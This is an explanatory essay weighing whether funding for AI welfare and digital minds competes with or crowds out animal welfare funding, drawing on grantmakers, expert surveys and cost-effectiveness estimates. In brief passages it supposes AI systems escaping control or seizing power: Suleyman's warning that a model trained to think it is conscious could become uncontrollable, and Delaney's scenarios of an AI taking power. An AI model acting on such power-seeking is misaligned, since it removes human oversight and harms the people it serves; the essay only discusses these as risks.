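The Rethink Priorities team that studies digital minds also builds models for comparing humans with other species. In 2025 it worked on the consciousness model and the estimate of future digital minds. In early 2026 the organisation had no work scheduled to improve its welfare ranges. AI research may have taken time the team could have spent studying shrimp, but a shortage of money for the animal estimates would explain the lack of planned work equally well. No one at Rethink Priorities has publicly given either reason.

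Longview Philanthropy's 2026 call seems more likely to draw people away from AI safety than from animal work, since the candidates it described included technical AI researchers and people finishing AI safety fellowships. Longview also offered to pay for digital minds work at existing organisations, but said it would consider whether the subject suited them and did not want to "undermine organizations doing important work on other issues". It evidently thought a grant could do harm by drawing good people away from other work.

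Grantmakers' time is limited too. In March 2025 Oehlsen, whose portfolio had included farm animals, became president of Open Philanthropy and began supervising its AI work. A colleague, Otis Reid, took over her old portfolio. Her promotion moved an experienced manager towards AI, though Open Philanthropy was not yet free to recommend digital minds grants to Good Ventures. Moskovitz attributed his own lack of attention for digital minds to AI safety, not to animals.

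#### A limited appetite for unusual causes

Perhaps a donor will support only so many causes that look strange to outsiders. If so, shrimp welfare and digital minds could compete for the same donor's money even though neither needs much. But a simple version of this idea doesn't fit what happened in June 2024, when Good Ventures became more cautious and stopped funding shrimp welfare and declined to fund digital minds at the same time.

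The October 2025 reopening fits the idea of competition a little better, since it included digital minds but apparently not invertebrates. But Good Ventures never said it had room for only one of them, and Moskovitz had already given a separate reason for his doubts about insects. The Navigation Fund had been willing to take on both.

### Do the fields help each other?

Research on animal sentience and research on digital minds may each make the other cheaper or better. Rethink Priorities' researchers had to decide which signs count as evidence and how much to trust conflicting theories, whether they were scoring animals or AI systems. Davis says unrestricted gifts funded the start of both the moral weight project and the early research on digital consciousness. Donors interested in one field who gave without conditions may therefore have helped start research in the other.

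The methods for studying animal sentience and digital minds overlap only in part. If an animal gives up food to avoid an injury, that is some evidence that it feels pain, but a language model can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any, because it learned from human writing. Skill at weighing uncertain evidence transfers between the fields more easily than the tests do.

The fields also share meetings. According to The Digital Minds Newsletter, London and New York each hosted an AI, Animals, and Digital Minds Conference in 2025, and the Sentient Futures Summit in February 2026 included talks on AI consciousness by Cameron Berg, Derek Shiller and Robert Long. Longview pays its digital minds fellows to attend the annual summit of the NYU centre, which studies animals as well. Researchers could easily meet people from the other field at these events, but there are no figures for how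 many changed subjects afterwards or how many donors gave to both.

Some projects deal with both AI and animals but don't examine whether AI systems have welfare. *Request for Proposals for AI x Animals* (2026) announced a pooled fund with money from The Navigation Fund, Coefficient Giving and Stray Dog Institute. Its organisers thought they could spend about $500,000 well and were seeking up to $200,000 of it from further donors. They wanted to help animal advocates use AI and prepare for its effects on farms, such as automated systems that monitor livestock or make it easier to farm fish and insects on a larger scale. The $35,198 that Animal Charity Evaluators awarded Rethink Priorities was also for work on how AI may affect farmed animals, particularly fish and shrimp. Counting such projects as AI welfare would exaggerate the overlap between the fields, and they add to the competition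 animal charities face for grants.

Getting AI systems to take animals' interests into account could be a more genuine link between the two fields. Longview's call included work to ensure that AI companies build models that consider the interests of sentient beings. If a project persuaded a company to do that, fish and shrimp might benefit from money that donors gave for digital minds. Longview has not published its awards, so it is unclear whether it has funded any such project.

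#### Donors who give to both

Either field would help the other most by attracting a donor who later funds both. McCaleb, who Habryka thought was among the donors attracted by unusual subjects, is the obvious candidate, but his foundation's grants do not show that an interest in one field led to the other. He may have been interested in both from the start.

Dated gift histories could settle more of this. If donors who began with animals later gave to digital minds, and their animal gifts kept growing as fast as those of similar donors who never gave to digital minds, the fields would not be competing for their money. A fall in their animal gifts would point to competition. To show that one field brings in money for the other, the histories would also have to show that donors discovered the second field through the first.

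Longview's applicants have told it what they would do without its money. A count of how many would otherwise work on animals, AI safety or something unrelated would show which field loses staff, without identifying anyone. For Good Ventures, the best evidence would be the yearly budgets for farm animals, AI safety and digital minds before and after October 2025, including money from other donors.

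The Navigation Fund's decision on whether to renew its insect grants beyond 2026 could also help show whether the two fields compete for McCaleb's money. If it cut them while Astera expanded its digital sentience work, competition would look more likely, though disappointing results from the insect research could also explain the cuts. If funding for both grew, McCaleb would probably not be choosing between them, at least while his fortune could support both.

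## Whether AI welfare draws a disproportionate share

AI welfare could be getting too much or too little money even if none of it would otherwise have gone to animals. People who call its share disproportionate may be comparing it with any of four things, and whether they are right depends on which one they use.

| Money should follow | Likely verdict on AI welfare | What the verdict depends on |
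|---|---|---|
| Beings alive now | Too much | Few or no current AI systems can feel |
| Probability of sentience | Too much, compared with insects | Funders should judge today's AI systems and ignore later ones |
| Beings expected in future | Too little | Digital minds arrive within decades and multiply quickly |
| What an extra dollar achieves now | Unclear | Early work can change how people later treat AI systems |

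Only the last row shows a donor where to give, because spending on a huge problem is a poor use of money if nobody can do anything about it. The other three rows still matter because they limit how much good a successful grant could do.

### Money and attention

Birnbaum guesses that funding for digital minds is in the "low millions". If that means $3 million, the field gets about 22 times what animal charities spent specifically on farmed insects, and more than they spent on shrimp. But it gets less than they spent on farmed fish, and only about 1 percent of what they spent on all animals used for food. So the complaint is strong only for insects and, less clearly, for shrimp. Donors could also fix the imbalance without cutting funding for AI welfare, since raising spending on farmed insects to $3 million would take about 1 percent of the spending on food animals.

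Public attention is harder to measure, and no count comparing press coverage of AI and insect sentience is available. Still, AI sentience gets a lot of coverage for a field with perhaps 50 full-time workers. The Digital Minds Newsletter reported that AI consciousness came up regularly in technology journalism in 2025. According to a later issue, *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, *The Guardian* asked several researchers for their views on it in 2026.

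Some of the attention is hostile and unlikely to bring in grants. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued that AI systems feel nothing, and that a system trained to think it might be conscious could become impossible to control. On that view, any spending on model welfare is too much. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, made the milder argument that other problems deserve scarce resources more.

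Birnbaum's suggestion that digital minds have a status insects lack is a believable impression, but it is mainly about people choosing careers. Attention to digital minds could also hurt animals even if no grants moved. A reader of Leenaert's *We waited too long to take animal sentience seriously* expected people to start sympathising with humanoid robots that are "empty inside" while ignoring billions of animals that certainly suffer.

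### Is an ant more likely to be sentient than a chatbot?

In Vox's *What's more likely to be sentient* (2026), an interviewer put this question to Jeff Sebo, who works on both animals and AI. Sebo agreed that an ant is more likely to be sentient than ChatGPT. He puts the probability that insects are sentient at 20 to 40 percent.

Sebo looks for features that accompany feelings in humans, such as tending a wound, responding to painkillers, or having nerves that carry injury signals to the brain. Some insects become more sensitive after an injury, and some weigh avoiding harm against other goals. Bumblebees roll small wooden balls, apparently in play. He treats all this as evidence of feelings, but not proof.

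Inferring consciousness from behaviour works badly for a chatbot, because it learned to describe feelings from human writing. *My current takes on AI welfare*, a 2024 EA Forum post, accepts that animals may be conscious because their behaviour resembles that of conscious humans in many ways, but doubts that anyone could find out, even in principle, whether a digital mind is conscious. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) goes further and argues that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely, though it doesn't rule out that some artificial systems could be conscious.

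Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, whose median estimate was a 4.5 percent chance that someone would create a digital mind by the end of 2025. If funders divided money by probability alone, using this estimate and Sebo's figures, insects would get four to nine times as much as AI. AI gets about 22 times as much as farmed insects, so the real split differs from the probability-based one by a factor of roughly 100 to 200. The comparison is a little unfair to AI because the survey counted only minds with about as much capacity for welfare as a human.

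Funders don't go by the probability of sentience alone. If they did, they would favor cows, since almost everyone agrees that cows can feel. Sebo doesn't conclude that AI welfare should lose money. He expects AI systems in the near future to be stronger candidates for sentience than current ones, and he thinks a realistic possibility is enough reason to prepare. He accepts that caring a lot about AI and nothing about animals can be a kind of hypocrisy. That criticism is fair for some people, but it doesn't fit the main funders of AI welfare well, because several of them also fund animal work.

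### Grilo's estimate

In *Increasing the welfare of soil animals will remain much more cost-effective* (2025), Vasco Grilo, who writes on the EA Forum, tried to estimate the cost of improving digital welfare. He compared it with the cost of helping tiny animals in the soil and concluded that helping soil animals would be more cost-effective for at least a few decades.

He assumed that a computer produces as much welfare per operation as the brain of a fully healthy person. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 3.16 × 10^22 in a year. The best-value hardware in late 2023 performed 4.2 × 10^18 operations per dollar. So:

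healthy digital years per dollar = (4.2 × 10^18) ÷ (3.16 × 10^22) ≈ 0.00013

At that rate, one year of good digital life costs about $7,500.

For soil animals, Grilo started with a charitable fund that saves human lives. Feeding the people it saves takes farmland, which he thought held fewer ants, termites, springtails, mites and nematodes (tiny worms) than the land it replaced. He guessed that these animals have bad lives on balance, so he counted preventing 5.07 billion animal-years per dollar as a benefit. To compare them with humans, he assumed that welfare ranges are proportional to the square root of the number of neurons, so an animal with a hundredth of a human's neurons would have a tenth of a human's range.

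A dollar given to the fund was estimated to do 530 million times as much good as a dollar spent running happy digital minds. The price of computing would have to halve 29 times to close that gap, which would take about 61 years at the recent pace of one halving every 2.1 years. Grilo expected it to take longer, because chips may hit physical limits on energy efficiency after improving by a factor of 50 to 1,000.

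The part of the argument about soil animals has since largely failed. It assumed that these animals have bad lives and that farmland reduces their numbers, but by December 2025 Grilo was very uncertain about both. Reversing either assumption alone turns the benefit into a harm. The original result never required much confidence that the animals' lives are bad. With billions of animals, an average estimate that their lives are slightly bad produces an enormous expected benefit, even if the chance that they are bad is barely above one half. Grilo now recommends research on soil animals over attempts to change how people use land.

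Grilo's figures also allow a comparison with hens, which is sturdier because it doesn't depend on a theory about soil. He estimates that campaigns against cages produce 0.701 healthy human years per dollar, about 5,300 times his figure for digital minds. The comparison still assumes equal welfare per operation, which Grilo thought was generous to AI because current systems may feel nothing. Lucius Caviola asked in a comment whether digital minds might produce welfare much more efficiently than humans, though they would have to be about 5,300 times as efficient to match the cage campaigns.

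A more basic problem is that AI welfare funders pay for research, training and policy work that might affect how companies and governments treat AI systems later, not for computer time to run happy minds. When Caviola raised this, Grilo replied that the world would be so different after 29 halvings that acting now would be like trying 61 years ago to influence today's AI systems. But 61 years is how long computing takes in his model to become as cheap a source of welfare as the soil animals. Digital minds could be common long before that, and Birnbaum objected that early research might have an outsized effect if they were. Grilo's argument against paying to run digital minds is good, but it gives funders only a weak reason to refuse research grants.

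### Known suffering first

Yaqi Grover's *With the influx of new funding, don't hunt for new problems* (May 2026) responded to an essay that predicted hundreds of billions of dollars in new philanthropy and a shortage of organisations to spend it. Grover argued that donors should spend far more of that money on relieving suffering that people have already identified, such as that of hens in cages, ducks without water, and feeder fish that predators eat alive.

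Grover doesn't mention digital minds. The post's targets are civic projects, art and human flourishing, and Grover ranks preventing human extinction above helping animals. Applying the argument to AI welfare requires another premise, that relieving suffering that certainly exists should take priority over preventing suffering that may exist later on a larger scale. Many people would accept that premise, but not someone who counts future beings equally and multiplies by their number.

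Several commenters liked the conclusion but wanted a better argument for it. Erich Grunewald pointed out that the amount animals suffer doesn't by itself make them the better cause to fund, since a funder also has to know what the money would accomplish. Another reader said the post barely discussed tractability and asked for lists of projects that were ready to start.

Itsi Weinstock gave a stronger reason, which was that new causes mostly lack people while animal welfare mostly lacks money, so an extra dollar should achieve more for animals. But Longview could not fund $2.5 million of proposals in 2025, which suggests that digital minds work lacks money too. Another commenter, Carlos Ferrao, doubted that animal groups could yet use as much money as Grover had in mind.

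### Why the share might be too small

The most common argument for spending more on AI welfare comes from the history of farming. Leenaert, an animal advocate, thinks people would never have treated animals as they do if they had understood them before coming to depend on them. He gives the example of Happy, an elephant in a New York zoo whom campaigners asked the courts to recognise as a legal person. He reports that an important reason they lost was that the consequences for society would have been too vast. He expects the same reluctance once the economy depends on AI, so he wants at least some people to work on AI's moral status now.

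In the 2024 forum debate, the commenter Trammell offered a more hopeful case. Hinduism discouraged eating meat in India long before factory farming existed. Indians eat less meat as a result, and factory farms seem to be less widespread there.

These examples support the claim that habits are hard to change once people rely on them, but they are weaker evidence that a few dozen researchers can set those habits. Religious teaching shaped Indian diets over many centuries, and nobody knows whether a small group of animal advocates in the 1930s could have stopped battery cages. Birnbaum raises a related doubt, arguing that moral concern often collapses when it requires sacrifice. If that happens with AI, companies' incentives will matter much more than what anyone wrote beforehand.

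#### What the surveyed experts expect

Most of the numbers behind the claim that AI welfare is underfunded come from the expert survey Caviola and Saad ran in February and March 2025. The median respondent gave a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 20 percent chance that someone would create one by 2030, rising to 40 percent by 2040 and 50 percent by 2050.

The survey then asked how quickly the total capacity for welfare would grow, assuming that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040.

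| Combined capacity of all digital minds | Median years after the first one | Mean years, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 | 12.9 |
| 1 million humans | 2 | 33.2 |
| 1 billion humans | 5 | 89.2 |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 | 497.6 |

Respondents expected fast growth because software is easy to copy. A company able to train one digital mind would probably have enough chips to run many. If each mind needed as much computing power as a human brain, a trillion minds would need 10^27 operations a second. Some respondents thought that much computing power, after allowing for better algorithms, might exist when the first digital mind appeared.

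The medians and means are so far apart because a minority expected growth to take centuries. Assuming that digital minds exist by 2040 also favours estimates of fast growth, since they are probably fairly easy to make in a world that produces them that soon. Most respondents had some connection to effective altruism, AI safety or the LessWrong forum, and Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously.

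The estimates for digital minds remain large even when weighted by their probability. A 40 percent chance of a digital mind by 2040, multiplied by roughly even odds of reaching a trillion humans' worth of welfare capacity within ten years, gives a 20 percent chance of reaching that capacity by 2050. The expected capacity is therefore equivalent to 200 billion humans, more than four times the highest of the earlier estimates for all farmed shrimp. If the experts are ten times too confident, it falls to 20 billion, which is below that shrimp estimate.

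#### What the money buys so far

The University of Toronto started a three-year pilot in autumn 2026 with Longview's support. The university's *Artificial Consciousness Initiative* lists one postdoctoral fellow, workshops, a speaker series and links with other institutes, but no budget. If this is typical, funders are still paying individual philosophers to meet and think, and one more such grant would noticeably enlarge the field.

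*Digital minds governance*, a 2026 summary of expert interviews, reports that every interviewee who discussed field-building and research funding favoured increasing them. People usually think the subject they study needs more money, so this agreement doesn't prove much.

### The case for waiting

In the first week of July 2024, just after Good Ventures declined to fund digital minds, users of the EA Forum debated whether AI welfare should be a priority for effective altruism (EA Forum, *AI Welfare Debate Week*, 2024). The debate week defined a priority as at least 5 percent of the movement's money and talent. In *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2024), Nathan Young noted that animal welfare received about that much, and thought that share was a bit high for AI "given that animals exist and AIs don't". He guessed that insects got less than half a percent. Someone could reject the 5 percent target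 and still think that a few million dollars a year is too little for AI welfare.

Ben Millwood argued for waiting in the same thread, because people will understand AI much better in future and may have better intellectual tools in general. Most mistakes about AI welfare also seemed fixable to him, unlike human extinction. He thought spending nothing on AI welfare "isn't obviously a mistake". He was happy to start now on animals and poverty, because people already know some useful things to do.

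A second version of the argument holds that money for AI welfare would do more good in AI safety today. If humanity keeps control of advanced AI, it could take its time over moral questions, including how to treat digital minds, with help from very capable AI systems. If humanity loses control, earlier writing on AI welfare would not influence a hostile AI.

Delaney, in *Is AI welfare work puntable?*, finds this fairly compelling but thinks it leaves out two likely outcomes. A small group, or an AI with partly human values, might take power and make its own views permanent before anyone had reflected properly. Or different groups might spread into space without ever coordinating, keeping whatever opinions they already held. In either case, what people and AI models believed about digital minds beforehand would matter a great deal.

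Delaney concludes that the chance that people will make a wise, unhurried decision later reduces the value of working now by a factor of a few, not a hundred. For example, if there is a two-thirds chance that later reflection would fix everything, early work keeps a third of its value. Delaney also estimates that spending on AI welfare is 50 to 100 times lower than spending on AI safety, so a small extra sum could make a big difference to AI welfare work.

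Another part of the same essay supports the other side. Delaney supposes that a future with good reflection is worth 100 and one without it is worth 5. Making the bad future 1 percent better adds at most 0.05, while making the good future one percentage point more likely adds 0.95, at least 19 times as much. A donor who believed those numbers and thought the two improvements cost the same should fund work that makes careful reflection more likely and leave most AI welfare research for later. Delaney replies that a future full of mistreated digital minds could be much worse than nothing, in which case preventing it is worth more than 0.05.

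Millwood and Young also disagreed about how long preparation takes. Young guessed that a training programme would take about three years to set up and another three to produce experts. A programme starting in late 2026 would therefore produce its first experts at the end of 2032, but the surveyed experts gave a 20 percent chance of a digital mind by 2030. Millwood replied that society would discuss AI welfare more than once, so missing the first discussion would not be a disaster. Birnbaum also argues for starting early because, even if an advanced AI could work out how to treat digital minds, people would need to have done much of the work themselves before they could trust its answer.

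As a compromise, Delaney suggests pursuing field-building and small, uncontroversial policies now, such as letting a model leave a conversation. Most of the hard technical and philosophical research would wait for better AI, except where it attracts good people or improves those policies. This would change which grants AI welfare funders make more than how much they give.

### How strong is the evidence for animal grants?

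In June 2026, *animal welfare has an evidence problem* (matthes, 2026) seriously challenged Millwood's remark that people already know how to help animals. In the post, matthes, a computer scientist who had moved into animal welfare, gave reasons for no longer donating to animal charities. After examining shrimp stunning and cage-free reforms, two of the field's best-known measures, matthes found the evidence for both surprisingly thin.

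#### Shrimp stunning

When Shrimp Welfare Project signed its first agreement to supply stunners in 2023, only one study had tested electric shocks on whiteleg shrimp, the species the stunners were for. It used six animals for each method. A slurry of ice and water weakened the heartbeat within seconds, but a regular beat returned when the researchers put the shrimp back in warm water. After a shock, the shrimp moved again within five to ten minutes, although their hearts never returned to normal.

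A second study, released in 2026, recorded electrical activity in the shrimp's main nerve cluster, with four to six animals per treatment. Activity fell by 90 percent within half an hour in only three of the six shrimp given a weak shock and then put in slurry at 0°C, a worse result than with slurry alone. In all four shrimp given a strong shock and then the same slurry, activity fell by 90 percent within two minutes.

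matthes concluded that a strong shock may add little if the slurry is cold enough, and that stunning without proper slurry could make things worse, because injured shrimp might wake up and die slowly. Shrimp Welfare Project replied that the second study had since appeared in the journal *Aquaculture* and that the charity also draws on unpublished evidence, some of which it cannot share publicly. David Reinstein of The Unjournal, which arranges reviews of research, had an AI model audit the evidence. The audit that Reinstein posted found that stunning may have more potential than chilling, but only with the right settings for the species.

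The dispute weakens one of the strongest arguments for giving to shrimp welfare, that donors can check the results. Donors can check that a farm uses a stunner, but they can't yet be confident that the shrimp suffer less.

#### Cage-free reforms

For hens, matthes relied mainly on death rates. In one large American study, more than twice as many birds died in a cage-free barn as in cages, some killed by other hens. Cynthia Schuck of the Welfare Footprint Institute, which estimates how much pain farm animals experience, replied that the egg industry had paid for the study and that the farmer had decades of experience with cages but none with cage-free barns. She also argued that deaths are a poor guide to welfare, because a farm can keep sick and miserable birds alive until they stop laying.

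Lewis Bollard of Coefficient Giving agreed that the field needs more evidence and said his team had spent over $20 million collecting it. But more than 50 studies had not settled even the question of death rates, and he didn't want to wait. By his rough estimate, 40 percent of his view came from a general expectation that animals like space, 30 percent from experiments showing that hens value things cages lack, and 10 percent from death rates.

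Schuck and Bollard make the stronger argument about hens, because death rates are only one sign of welfare and experience with cage-free barns varies so much. The criticism of shrimp stunning is harder to answer with public information, but it doesn't strengthen the case for AI welfare by much. matthes explicitly opposed taking money away from animals and wanted new donations to pay for research first. Researchers can also test a stunner at different settings and measure the effect on the shrimp, while nobody has a comparable measurement for an AI model.

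Experiments could not settle some disagreements about how to spend money on animals. In *Factory Farming 2.0*, the newsletter Collectively Gary (2026) attacked a charity that was hiring staff to run a commercial chicken farm and test improvements there, objecting that donors were taking on risks for an industry they wanted to end. Beyond Cage Free's *An action plan for a plant based future* (2026) is an open letter asking people with AI fortunes to fund a move to plant-based food. A donor who agrees with either will think that some of the new money for animals does little good.

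### What AI welfare grants would have to achieve

In the discussion of Longview Philanthropy's private fund, a commenter sceptical of the fund clarified that good grants in digital sentience may not exist yet. He thought field-building had almost no value because most recruits would study whether current systems are conscious and never consider which minds will exist in the distant future. That objection matters little to a donor who cares mainly about the next few decades.

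In the 2024 debate, Reinstein raised a doubt that applies to any time scale. He was unsure whether digital systems could feel, and much less sure that people could ever tell what makes those systems happy or unhappy. If he is right, a company that wanted to treat its models well would not know how. Young thought early work might even make the problem worse. Delaney sees one benefit that would remain even if some of these doubts are correct. If researchers learn what AI systems want and which of those wants are easy to satisfy, people could offer a system enough that it has less reason to seize power, whether or not it feels anything.

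By Grilo's estimate, $3 million spent on cage-free campaigns for hens produces about 2.1 million healthy human years. The discounted survey figures average 200 billion humans' worth of digital minds in 2050. By a rough calculation, a year's spending on AI welfare would match the benefit to hens if it improved those minds' lives, for a single year, by about 1/100,000 of a healthy human year per human equivalent.

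People who trust the forecasts think AI welfare is badly underfunded because the required improvement sounds easy to achieve, but its small size is no evidence that the work will achieve it. A fellowship might change nothing, or might help to establish a bad rule that lasts. The required improvement also depends on the assumptions. It rises to one part in 1,000 if the chance of so many digital minds is 0.2 percent instead of 20, and falls if cage-free reforms do less good than Grilo assumed. No AI welfare funder has published an estimate of how much its grants change the way people will treat digital minds.
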